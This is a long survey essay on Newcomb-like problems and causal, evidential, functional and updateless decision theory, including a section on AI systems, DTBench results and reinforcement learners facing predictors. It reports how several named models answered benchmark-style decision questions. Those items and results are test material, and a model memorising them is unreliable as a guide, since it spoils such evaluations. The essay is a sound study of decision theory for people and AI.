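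Yudkowsky and Soares also say that everybody, whatever theory they hold, would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to hide the textbooks containing the correct theory from her. MacAskill answers that the theory he would want her to follow depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. One commenter objects that she already has the gene or lacks it, so her decision theory makes no difference.

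MacAskill's hope makes sense if learning that she follows EDT would be evidence that she doesn't have the gene. The commenter is asking what a parent could achieve by teaching her EDT. So even a parent's wishes can be understood either evidentially or causally.

### Testing theories like medicines

Greene wants to judge decision theories by their results instead of by the appeal of their axioms. He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied a game in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Orthodox game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and players who choose at random win half the time. Most people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is rational, whatever the rationale for it.

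Greene sets up his imaginary experiments like drug trials. He varies one thing, the independent variable, and works out the effect on the agent's payoff. He first has to turn the agent's beliefs into a situation, because Nozick's original story establishes only that the chooser has great confidence in the predictor, which doesn't determine who gets rich. Greene therefore imagines a situation in which her beliefs match the objective chances, and calculates the average payoffs there. He thinks people who say that one-boxers tend to be richer are already doing this without mentioning it.

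He applies the method to the philosopher James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. On Monday, a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a $1,000 bill. The previous Friday, the psychologist paid $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept it.

If acts are the independent variable, the experiment starts on Monday, when an experimenter tells people at random to accept or refuse. The million is equally common in both groups, so those who accept end up $1,000 richer on average. If theories are the independent variable, the experimenter starts before Friday by giving each person a theory that recommends either accepting or refusing. The psychologist then makes his predictions. If he is right 90% of the time, the refusers end up $799,000 ahead on average, as one-boxers do in the usual version.

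Both experiments measure causal effects, and neither contains a mistake. Greene concludes that one-boxers don't have to give up causal reasoning, because the two sides disagree about which treatment to test. In the smoking lesion problem, both experiments favour smoking, because neither smoking nor a theory that recommends it causes the lesion. A third kind of experiment would leave the lesion or the prediction uncontrolled and record how people who make each choice fare. This would measure a correlation instead of an effect, but Greene doesn't expect that to bother an evidentialist.

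He also discusses a problem of Ahmed's in which Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. The man can pay $1 to let a coin that Death can't predict choose the city. Half of those who pay survive, and nearly everyone else dies, so people do far better if they follow a theory that recommends paying. It is less clear that an experiment on acts would favour paying. With Death's location fixed, going to Aleppo because of the coin has the same effects as going there without it, except that it costs $1 more.

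Greene prefers to test theories rather than acts because he finds it odd to treat rationality as a handicap, like ignorance or bad luck. He thinks that if people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who do best should be the most rational. Testing theories is also necessary for studying people with limited time and brainpower, because how well a theory works for them depends on how long its calculations take, whereas an act has the same results however they arrived at it.

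A causalist can accept all of Greene's results without becoming a one-boxer. She can say that her choice on Monday was whether to take the psychologist's banknote, not which theory to follow. She already agreed with Lewis that a predictor can make irrational people rich, which the experiment on theories confirms. Greene explains clearly what the two sides disagree about, but he tests theories because of an intuition about rationality that a committed two-boxer doesn't share.

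Greene's score doesn't always agree with FDT either. If the psychologist made his prediction before the agent was born, no theory she adopts could affect it. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her theory. An FDT agent would still refuse the bill if she thought the prediction depended on her decision procedure.

### What counts as the agent

Greene's experiments assume that we know who is making the decision. Sylvester Kollin argues that FDT and CDT disagree about that too. He uses Scott Garrabrant's grid, which sorts theories by whether they are causal or evidential, whether their followers update on their observations, and whether they treat an agent as a particular physical thing or as an algorithm that may run in several places. On this grid, FDT is an updateless version of CDT for agents who are algorithms, so comparing it with ordinary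 CDT tests two differences at once.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the FDT agent has nothing to update on, so she cooperates only because she counts her twin as herself.

Kollin illustrates the problem using "genetic decision theory", whose followers think that an agent is her genetic material. On this view, identical twins are a single agent, so they cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, they get 7 each, while twins who follow CDT get 4 each. Hardly anyone would take this as evidence that people are their genes. Kollin compares the contest between FDT and CDT to one between two hedonistic utilitarians who disagree only about which beings are conscious. They will often give different advice, but we learn nothing about ethics from the difference.

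The same point affects the smoking lesion problem. An EDT agent who sees herself as an algorithm could reason that she would be smoking because of her decision theory, whereas other people smoked because of the lesion. Their cancer rates would then be no evidence about her own risk, and she would smoke, as an FDT agent does. FDT's apparent advantage over EDT might come from the view of agents built into FDT.

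Commenters reply that genetic decision theory does badly even with identical twins. If one twin follows it and the other follows CDT, the first cooperates, expecting to get 7, but the second defects and the first gets 1. The twins made different decisions, so they were not one agent. On this view, people can check empirically what counts as the same agent, and those who follow a theory that gets it wrong will lose money. One commenter adds that a causalist in Newcomb's problem makes a similar mistake if she is sure that she has no copies.

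Kollin agrees about the genes and says this is his point, because the objection to the genetic view is that it is inaccurate, not that it leads to low payoffs. He doesn't think this refutes CDT. A causalist can recognise that the predictor has a literal copy of her in its head, and ignore the copy because she can't affect it.

The payoffs support his view. A CDT agent who faces an exact copy can correctly predict that both of them will defect and get 4, and an FDT agent can correctly predict that both will cooperate and get 7. The two agents disagree about what would have happened if the CDT agent had cooperated. She thinks her copy would have defected anyway, and observing the game can't show whether that is true. Checking predictions therefore rules out genetic decision theory but not CDT or FDT.

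Kollin's stronger claim, that comparing the two theories directly is meaningless, goes too far. Two FDT agents get a total of 14 and two CDT agents get a total of 8, however we define an agent. His argument does show that these totals alone don't establish that the FDT agent chose better, because that also depends on how much of the result each agent was choosing.

### Is it enough to avoid a sure loss?

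Perhaps everyone can at least agree that a decision theory shouldn't lead its followers into a plan that is certain to leave them worse off than another available plan. Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni argue in *Winning isn't enough* that this requirement settles very little. The familiar arguments for it include those based on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. These arguments show that an agent can avoid sure losses only if she behaves as though she were maximising expected utility under some prior. They don't establish which prior, or that she must make her decisions by calculating with one.

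The street vendor choosing between umbrellas and sunglasses should expect to do better with umbrellas if the chance of rain is above about 34%. A vendor who puts the chance at 30% will stock sunglasses, one who puts it at 40% will stock umbrellas, and neither choice guarantees a loss. A third vendor may be willing to say only that the chance is between 20% and 50%. She can rule out any plan that does worse than some alternative at every probability in that range, and choose freely among the rest. She can also avoid sure losses, as long as she doesn't keep switching plans partway through.

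The requirement does count against the CDT buyer in the Adversarial Offer, who pays $0.20 on Monday to cancel a sale that he could have declined for nothing on Tuesday. But Clifton and DiGiovanni mention a view called time-slice rationality, defended by the philosopher Brian Hedden, on which you on Monday and you on Tuesday are different decision-makers. Monday's buyer can't choose what Tuesday's buyer will do, so on this view he may be right to pay, and neither buyer is irrational.

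Other ways of defining success don't narrow the choice of theory much further. Past results are a guide only if whatever made a rule work before will make it work again, and that assumption needs some other justification. There are also hardly any past results for near-perfect predictors. Some learning methods provably approach the best possible performance, but the proofs assume unlimited attempts and outcomes that the learner can observe. One can also reject a rule because its advice in some case looks wrong, and much of the argument over Bomb is of this kind. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that this means no longer judging rules by their consequences.

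Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that beliefs and decisions must also rest on principles that people accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight. A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* objects that these principles are practical too, because we would drop any of them if it kept leading us to false conclusions. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply with an argument from Yudkowsky. The hypothesis that Occam's razor works until a certain date and then stops fits its record just as well as the hypothesis that it always works. We prefer the second because it is simpler, so our defense of Occam's razor already assumes it.

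Another reader objected that nobody thinks avoiding sure losses is enough to tell people what to do. That may be true of careful writers, but an advocate who says FDT wins in some stronger sense has to choose a stronger score, and the table shows that her rivals can choose different ones.

### Whether there is a fact to discover

If each theory ranks first by its own measure, there may be no fact about which theory is best. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* defends this view and compares the debate to an argument about the best programming language rather than one about the structure of benzene.

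People resist this view because it usually seems obvious what makes one choice better than another. The essay's counterexample is Floating Decision Theory, which advises someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building to float to the ground as she passes the fifth floor. Anyone who could take this advice would do extremely well, but we give the theory no credit because floating isn't a real option. If a predictor is certain to be right, only one of the options in Newcomb's problem is physically possible for a given agent, so comparing it with the other means imagining something that can't happen.

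Which theory wins depends on which question we ask. Suppose a miracle overrides the agent's brain at the moment of choice, after the prediction. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 more, so CDT wins. If we instead compare how actual one-boxers and two-boxers do, EDT wins. We could also imagine the miracle happening earlier, when the agent's character first forms, so that the predictor sees its effects. The essay lists eight such questions, including some about which programmers write the most successful agents. Once we pick one, we can calculate the answer, and there is nothing left to debate.

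This is a good argument against treating "better" as self-explanatory, but it doesn't help somebody decide whether to take one box or two. She only wants money, which all of these scores measure.

In the most promising reply, a commenter compares decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. People then had the four elements, alchemy, metalworking and cooking, each useful for different purposes, and might well have concluded that no way of thinking about materials was best. Then chemists found one that was far more accurate and useful than any before it. The commenter sees probability theory, utility theory and Nash equilibrium as similar advances, and thinks recent progress suggests that more will follow.

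Another commenter answers that people could judge chemistry by whether it helped them make things. Decision theory would have a similar test if everyone were trying to design successful agents, but many of its debates seem to be about what rationality requires.

Some results support the comparison with chemistry. In problems with exact copies, a CDT agent who is a thirder can always accept the policy with the best ex ante score, although CDT and that policy had seemed to conflict. Mathematical work like this can reduce the disagreement between the theories, but it hasn't yet established which score to use where they still disagree.

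The anti-realist essay also argues that nobody asks which model of computation is the true one. A commenter points out that computer scientists have proved that some models are more powerful than others, and expects a similar partial ranking of decision theories. But computer scientists can compare two models by which problems each can solve, and they agree on what solving a problem means.

### Results that hold under every score

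Much of the subject doesn't depend on this dispute. Epoch AI publishes results from DTBench, a test created at Redwood Research of how well AI models reason about Newcomb-like problems. Oesterheld, who doubts that there is an agreed metric, wrote most of the questions. Of the 537 questions, 407 have objectively correct answers. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

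The three scores also agree whenever the agent's choice isn't evidence of anything it doesn't cause and others haven't predicted it. One example is the vendor's choice without a forecast, so that case rules out strong dominance between any two of the four theories whichever score is used.

Some rules are weakly dominated on all three scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent who always cooperates does as well against an exact copy as an EDT, FDT or UDT agent, since they all cooperate there. Against opponents who always defect or always cooperate, she does worse than those agents on every score, because the opponents' choices don't depend on hers.

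No theory can dominate all its rivals in this way. In Newcomb's problem, the causal score favours taking both boxes and the evidential score favours taking one, so a theory that ranks first on one score ranks below some rival on the other.

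## What each theory says about replacing itself

If no score is neutral, perhaps agents can compare the theories without a score. A follower of CDT can use CDT to decide which theory should govern her later decisions. Philosophers call this reflection. The theory she would pick is CDT's successor theory, and a theory is self-endorsing if its followers would choose to keep it. If followers of CDT and EDT would all switch to UDT, and followers of UDT would keep it, UDT would have a claim to be the best theory by the standards of all three.

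Pettigrew (2023) uses a similar test in *On choosing how to choose*. He calls a theory self-recommending if it is one of the permissible options when you use it to choose a decision theory. He shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test, and argues that this counts against them. CDT and EDT agents maximise expected utility, but in some problems they too would choose to change theories.

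### A causalist between two predictions

Carla follows CDT and will face two separate Newcomb problems on Thursday. One predictor examined her on Monday and has already either filled the opaque box in the first problem or left it empty. Another will examine her on Wednesday and do the same for the second problem. Each predictor is right 90% of the time about what she eventually does, even if she changes her theory. On Tuesday, she can rewrite her decision rule however she likes.

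Let p be her probability on Tuesday that Monday's opaque box is full. Nothing she does now can affect that box, so she uses the same p for every rule. But her new rule will affect Wednesday's prediction. In the Wednesday problem, a rule of taking one box is worth $900,000 to her and a rule of taking both is worth $101,000. The four possible rules are therefore worth:

| | Wednesday problem: one box | Wednesday problem: both boxes |
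|---|---|---|
| Monday problem: one box | $1,000,000p + $900,000 | $1,000,000p + $101,000 |
| Monday problem: both boxes | $1,000,000p + $901,000 | $1,000,000p + $102,000 |

Whatever p is, her best option is to take both boxes in the Monday problem and one box in the Wednesday problem. If she kept CDT, she would take both boxes each time, so she gives it up. But she doesn't adopt FDT or UDT, whose followers take one box each time, because she expects that to earn $1,000 less than her best option.

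She averages $101,000 in the Monday problem and $900,000 in the Wednesday problem, for an average total of $1,001,000. The average total would have been $202,000 if she had kept CDT, and it is $1,800,000 for an FDT or UDT agent.

According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the moment of its creation has a "magical significance" for this successor. It takes one box if the predictor examined it, and both boxes if the predictor examined its CDT parent and worked out what she would create. Any agents it creates will treat the same moment as special. More generally, Soares and Fallenstein state that a CDT agent who can rewrite herself at time t will become an agent that always does what would have been best according to a causal evaluation made at t.

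The choice of t can reverse her decision. Suppose somebody is about to copy a CDT agent, who will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, she expects both players to inherit whatever rule she adopts. With the payoffs used earlier, a rule of cooperation gives her 7 and CDT gives her 4, so she switches. If she misses this chance and each player gets another one after the copying, neither switches. Their theory and values are the same as before, but neither can now affect the other's choice, so each takes that choice as given and would lose 3 by cooperating.

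Soares and Fallenstein use a case called Retro Blackmail to show how costly this can be. A researcher has obtained the original code of an automated trader that follows CDT. He can release a virus that will cost him and the trader $150 million each unless the trader pays him $100 million. He is cautious, so he will release it only if he is confident the trader will pay. Before he decides, the trader can rewrite itself to refuse.

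If the trader were an agent that would take this chance, the researcher could work that out from the original code and would leave the trader alone. But the trader can't change the code the researcher already has by rewriting itself now. If the virus is coming anyway, the trader would rather be free to pay $100 million than be bound to lose $150 million. It therefore stays as it is and pays the researcher. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the trader might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

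### An evidentialist's successor

An EDT agent in Carla's place would have no reason to switch. She regards her choice of rule as evidence about both predictions, so she expects to do best by taking one box each time, which she already does under EDT.

She might want to switch if the boxes were transparent, but only at the right time. Suppose a predictor that is 99% accurate forecasts whether she will leave the $1,000 if she sees two full boxes, and allows for any change she makes to her theory. The rule she would adopt for that situation depends on when she can switch:

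| When the agent can switch | Rule a CDT agent adopts | Rule an EDT agent adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | One box | One box |
| After the prediction, before she looks | Both boxes | One box |
| After she sees two full boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

Before the prediction, the CDT and EDT agents both compare $990,010 with $11,000. After it, the CDT agent regards the boxes' contents as fixed, while the EDT agent still regards her rule as evidence of them. Once the EDT agent has looked, her rule is no longer evidence of anything she doesn't know. As *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out, an EDT agent must understand the whole situation and be able to commit herself before she learns what the boxes hold. FDT and UDT agents would take one box at all three times, so they gain nothing from a chance to switch.

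In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that an EDT agent who could switch early enough wouldn't simply become updateless. In his example, Alice and Bob each choose an agent to play a game for them in which each player can pay $1 to send the other side $10. They can each deploy either a program that never sends money or an updateless EDT agent. Any two of these updateless agents will almost certainly act alike.

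Alice follows EDT. She thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either kind of player, and that her choice is no evidence about his. If she deploys an updateless agent, it will send the money, because it expects to gain 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. If Bob deploys one too, it will reason the same way and send $10 back. But Alice thinks Bob's updateless agent would send the $10 whichever player she deploys. She therefore expects $4 from deploying the updateless agent and $5 from deploying the program that never pays, so she chooses the program. If Bob thinks as she does, they both get nothing, although two updateless agents would have earned them $9 each.

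Finnveden suspects that this holds generally. An EDT agent wants her successor to cooperate with agents whose choices were correlated with hers when she created it, not with agents whose choices are correlated with the successor's. She also wants it to look for evidence about whose choices were correlated with hers. Finnveden assumes that nobody can observe or predict what anyone else deploys. If Alice and Bob could see each other's choices, the updateless agent would be much more attractive.

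### The argument for updateless theories

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says that followers of CDT and EDT can call their theories optimal in the same way that followers of FDT can. Demski replies that the theories differ when their followers can choose a procedure for later problems. He says followers of CDT and EDT would prefer FDT to their own theory in many of the standard examples, while followers of FDT would keep theirs.

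Carla's case supports a limited version of this claim. If she could choose only among the four theories, she would drop CDT, since the other three lead to one-boxing and are worth $798,000 more to her. But if she faced only the Monday problem, she would keep CDT. When she can choose any rule, FDT is her second choice. Her preference for FDT over CDT therefore depends on which problems she expects and which rules are available.

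Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove a form of self-endorsement for the version of UDT that compares whole policies. Instead of rewriting herself today in order to act a certain way tomorrow, an agent could pretend to rewrite herself and still act that way tomorrow. The two policies look identical from outside. If such policies always have the same expected utility, a UDT agent never strictly prefers to rewrite herself.

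Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self to decide. The act-by-act version of UDT leaves decisions for later, but agents that follow it can fail to coordinate, as in the two numbered rooms. In such cases, they would gain by becoming agents that compare policies.

They prove that followers of the act-by-act version have no reason to rewrite themselves if such coordination failures don't arise. In one version of the proof, the agent may be unsure what she will do later but must know how good that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

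In the comments on Demski's essay *In defense of open-minded UDT*, Finnveden doubts that even UDT agents would always keep their theory. An agent's decision at noon may be correlated with different things than her decision at breakfast about how to act at noon. At breakfast, she won't want her later self to make sacrifices because of correlations that exist only at noon. Demski answers that assuming the two decisions have the same correlations would rule this out, and that any proof of self-endorsement will need some assumption of this kind. Finnveden agrees that the assumption would be enough but thinks it is a big one. He doubts, for example, that a person who programs an AI to do something is correlated with the same agents as a superintelligence deciding whether to do it a thousand years later.

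### Why endorsing itself is not enough

UDT may endorse itself, but so do some much worse theories, including the rule that Carla's successor follows. If the successor considers a replacement on Friday, it will judge the options by what Carla could still affect on Tuesday, and by that standard its current rule is already the best. It will never choose to switch, although it averages $799,000 less than a UDT agent over the two problems. If Carla had been able to switch on Sunday, before either prediction, she would have chosen a different rule, which would also have endorsed itself.

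A theory could require its followers to keep it whenever they have the choice, and otherwise to do whichever act comes first in the alphabet. They would make terrible decisions and never give up the theory. Even a theory that permits every act meets Pettigrew's definition, because it permits choosing itself.

The test might still rule out some theories, but whether a theory passes depends on the class of problems. UDT agents will usually accept a credible offer of $1,000,000 to become something else. Demski and colleagues need their fairness assumption to exclude such offers, since otherwise the environment could punish agents just for keeping their theory. In a game of Chicken, an agent whose opponent can read her code might also gain by becoming a driver who never swerves.

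A theory can also endorse itself because its followers refuse to learn. In an example from Demski's essay, Omega comes back every week after a counterfactual mugging and asks for another $100, each time because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. By the agent's prior, paying is still worth $4,950 a week on average, so a UDT agent pays for as long as Omega keeps asking. Demski expects many people who would pay the first time to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

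He also imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update on observations. She lives on Earth and can see that she does. But if the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950 to her, she refuses to pay Omega even once, to earn a reward from lizards that don't exist. Agents need broad priors to learn about the world, and a broad prior will contain many strange possibilities like this one. Demski suspects that a UDT agent with such a prior would rewrite herself out of ignorance. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* likewise argues that consistency can conflict with learning in extreme cases.

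People who decide to become updateless also have to choose which of their past priors to use. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* imagines someone who isn't yet sure that updatelessness is right. She resolves that, if she is ever convinced, she will adopt the prior she has today, not the one she has by then. But if she is convinced, she might reflect that at fifteen, had she known about the idea, she would have resolved to adopt the prior she had at that age. It isn't obvious why today's resolution should count for more than that one.

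An agent's values can make her want to change her later self, whichever theory she follows. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai points out that values that refer to oneself aren't consistent under reflection. Suppose a selfish woman knows that a machine will soon make two copies of her. She cares about both, so she wants either copy to give up $1 if the other would get $10. Once the copies exist, each cares only about itself and keeps its dollar. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that agents don't have such values. Dai is no longer sure that UDT is even on the right track.

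### When a theory advises you to follow another

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more basic reason to doubt the test in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, then tells the robber to kill his children because he loves them. The robber can see that threats won't work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make what the man does under its influence rational.

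Parfit also imagines that Satan rules the universe. Satan can't change which theory of rationality is true, but he can ensure that believing it has bad effects by the theory's own standards. Whatever the true theory is, it would then imply that people should believe a different one. So this implication can't show that a theory is false.

A defender of UDT can object that Satan is unfair because he punishes people for what they believe. The robber is a better example for Parfit, since he cares only about what the father will do. But if the robber could predict the father accurately, a father who followed UDT might not need the drug. The drug would still help against a robber who couldn't otherwise tell whether the father would give in.

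Carla can answer the charge of inconsistency in a similar way. CDT gives her different advice on different days because her options differ. On Tuesday she chooses which rule to adopt, and her new rule will affect Wednesday's prediction. If she hasn't been able to switch, on Thursday she chooses which boxes to take, which won't affect either prediction. Demski and colleagues think a theory that recommends replacing itself is in some sense inconsistent, and Carla does want to prevent her later self from following CDT. But this shows that CDT is false only if a true theory of rational choice is always one its followers would want to keep, and Parfit's examples give causalists a good reason to reject that assumption.

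### Judging acts, dispositions and plans

Global CDT, MacAskill's proposal to apply CDT separately to acts, dispositions, rules and so on, allows both kinds of advice. On Tuesday, the best disposition for the Wednesday problem is to take one box, but on Thursday the best act is to take both. Someone with the best disposition will therefore perform an act that isn't the best, much like the man who takes Parfit's drug.

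Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, makes two objections to global CDT. First, it replaces a simple idea, that you should act as you would have committed yourself to act, with a long list of separate evaluations. Second, it doesn't recommend paying in counterfactual mugging if the agent first hears about the game after a deterministic coin has landed. She knows by then that the coin could not have landed the other way, so even a disposition to pay has no causal benefit and costs her $100. The second objection will matter only to people who already think she should pay.

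David Gauthier's 1986 view goes further than MacAskill's. As Greene reports, Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. Suppose people can recognise each other's dispositions before they play a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who cooperates with those she expects to cooperate will get 7 when she plays with others like her. Someone who always defects will get 4, because nobody who recognises her will cooperate. Gauthier concluded that it is rational both to have the cooperative disposition and to act on it, even though defecting at the last moment would gain 3 more. Parfit agreed that it can be rational to acquire the disposition but denied that this makes the act rational.

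Schwarz describes a case, Newcomb's Revenge, that is awkward for theories like Gauthier's. The demon in the original problem in effect gives a million to anyone he believes has a one-boxing disposition. In Newcomb's Revenge, a demon does the same for anyone he believes has a two-boxing disposition. Schwarz thinks the two cases look completely analogous. If an agent might meet either demon, the better disposition depends on which meeting is more likely. On Gauthier's view, it could then be rational for her to take two boxes from the original demon because of another demon she never meets.

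McClennen described his 1990 book as a case for rationality "as a positive capacity, not a liability". His resolute choosers stick to the plans they have made, so they don't have to pay to restrain their later selves. The causal buyer in the Adversarial Offer paid $0.20 on Monday because he foresaw that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday. A resolute buyer would decide on Monday to buy nothing, keep to his decision and save the money. If the evidentialist in Newcomb Coin Toss were resolute, she could look at the light and still take the box for free, as she had planned, instead of paying $2,000 not to look.

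By assumption, the agents in both examples can't commit themselves in advance, so McClennen has to claim that a rational person can commit herself just by making up her mind.

### Keeping a commitment instead of choosing rationally

Schmied suggests that advocates of FDT and UDT could stop claiming that the disputed choices their theories recommend are rational. Suppose a near-perfect predictor knows an embarrassing secret about you and can threaten to reveal it unless you pay him $100. Making the threat is somewhat bad for him, so he will do it only if he expects you to pay. Everyone agrees that you would gain by committing beforehand to refuse. Schmied proposes making one "great commitment" for all such cases, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand.

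Someone who had made this commitment would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and take Left in Bomb. She could agree with MacAskill that burning to death is irrational, and do it anyway out of loyalty to her earlier self. Schmied describes such a person, who reaches for the safe box but can't bring himself to take it. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether real people could keep the commitment with their lives at stake.

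Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but this is true only if we ignore when the commitment is made. On Tuesday, Carla would gain by committing to take one box in the Wednesday problem, but by her own causal standard she would lose $1,000 by extending the commitment to the Monday problem. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted them accurately enough before they made the commitment. That is a reasonable answer for people, but not for the automated trader, because the researcher already has its original code.

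The scope of the commitment is also unclear when other people can make commitments too. In a $10 ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. One reader asked whether he had just committed to always demanding $9 in this game. That commitment would benefit him if the other player gives in, but not if she has committed to refusing anything less than half.

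In the comments on Schmied's post, Dai objects that the proposal gives up too much. He cares more about finding out what "rational" means than about making particular recommendations easier to accept. He doesn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational while there is still hope of a theory on which they should be rational at all times. Schmied replies that one could instead treat rationality as having two parts, one about making choices and the other about keeping commitments. He adds that commitment theory isn't his preferred view, and that he offers it mainly to start a conversation with people who find FDT absurd. Dai worries that it would win more converts in the short run but leave people more confused about what rationality is.

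## Choosing a decision theory for an AI system

Few people meet a predictor good enough for CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT to recommend different actions. An AI system can meet one much more easily because it is software. Its developer can run thousands of copies of it, test what it would do in a situation before putting it there, and sell it to customers who will learn its habits. *Embedded Agency* describes Newcomb-like problems as those an agent faces when the world contains several approximate copies of it. A system that can edit its own code or help train its successor can also choose the rule that it or its successor will use to make later decisions.

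The choice of decision theory can matter even when copies of a model aren't playing games against each other. Suppose thousands of people ask the same AI model whether to take their savings out of a shaky bank. If each instance expects the others to recommend withdrawing, it will recommend withdrawing too, and the bank will fail. If each instance assumes that they will all give the same answer it does, it will tell its user to leave the money in. Manifund's *Acausal safety*, a funding proposal by Chi Nguyen, Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld, suggests that models should consider this kind of problem before they give advice.

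### How AI models answer the standard problems

Oesterheld and colleagues published DTBench in 2024. Its 130 attitude questions test whether a model's answers agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that they found models with higher scores on DTBench's ability questions were more likely to take one box, as were models with higher scores on general benchmarks. This doesn't show that one-boxing is right, because more capable models may just have absorbed more from the people who write about decision theory online, many of whom are one-boxers.

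The same post reports an informal test of seven models in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes, and Gemini became much less confident.

An EDT or FDT agent should switch to taking both boxes unless the predictor is almost perfect. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, taking one box averages 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99, and taking both averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01. Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek did this calculation and switched. Grok got similar figures but still took one box, which the post describes as more principled, though none of the four theories recommends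 one box at that accuracy. Claude also took one box, because it would get $1,001 instead of $1,000, but that comparison is correct only if the predictor never errs.

A model that takes one box regardless of the numbers may have learned the usual answer to a famous puzzle rather than a theory that produces it. The same may be true of the smoking lesion problem, where six models said they would smoke and the seventh declined to answer. One-boxing and smoking are consistent with FDT, but also with evidential decision theory if the agent thinks her desire to smoke already gives her the evidence about the lesion that smoking would. The tester used only a few prompts, and the models' stated confidence changed with the wording.

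Other questions are even harder to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times it was asked whether an assistant must warn a programmer whose learning program would produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT. This counts as the CDT answer, but a model could also say no because it doesn't think assistants have to mention everything they notice.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

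Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different acts and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on how others expect them to behave. These learners estimate the average reward of each act, usually take the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally try something else.

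In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the learner is to take one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. The transparent box holds 5. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The average rewards are then:

- 10p for taking one box;
- 10p + 5 for taking both;
- p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p for the policy as a whole.

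The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But a learner that nearly always takes one box gets about 15 whenever it tries taking both. It therefore takes both boxes more often, and the predictor fills the opaque box less often. Eventually the learner takes both boxes almost every time and earns about 5. If it then tries taking one box, it usually gets nothing, so it has no reason to go back.

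Bell and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If such a learner settles on a policy, keeps experimenting and ends up with accurate estimates, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that each act it uses is at least as good as any other act, given that everyone expects the learner to follow that policy. In their Newcomb problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that stops experimenting early enough could get stuck taking one box, which would leave it better off.

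The learner has no model of causes and only averages its past rewards, but it ends up acting like a causalist because the predictor can't foresee its experiments. If the predictor could foresee every choice with 90% accuracy, including the experimental ones, the learner would usually find the box full when it took one box and empty when it took both, so it would learn to take one.

Either version could arise with a language model, which usually chooses its words partly at random. Someone who has the model and the starting number of its random-number generator can work out exactly what it will write, while someone who has only the model can work out how likely each answer is. Bell and colleagues consider this second kind of predictor more realistic for AI.

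Their practical example is a self-driving car. Suppose a developer runs an experiment in which each car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. She finds that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the slower journeys, so she makes every car drive carefully all the time. Other drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off. Journeys become much longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment missed these effects because it varied how the cars drove each day without giving them a reputation for careful driving.

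Ratifiable policies aren't always bad. In a version of Ahmed's problem about Death, where Death knows only how likely the man is to go to each city, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. But a learner that always takes its current favourite, apart from rare experiments, can't settle on an even split. Other problems have several ratifiable policies. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent that uses the learner's own policy, and each player gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. The learner may settle on *b* and earn 1 each time, because choosing *a* while the opponent chooses *b* would earn nothing.

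These results concern simple learners, and most real environments respond only partly to a system's policy. Bell and colleagues mention that a learner could avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single acts, but they don't know how practical that would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explores another kind of learner and argues that CDT and EDT both fail to capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

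### Training a language model against itself

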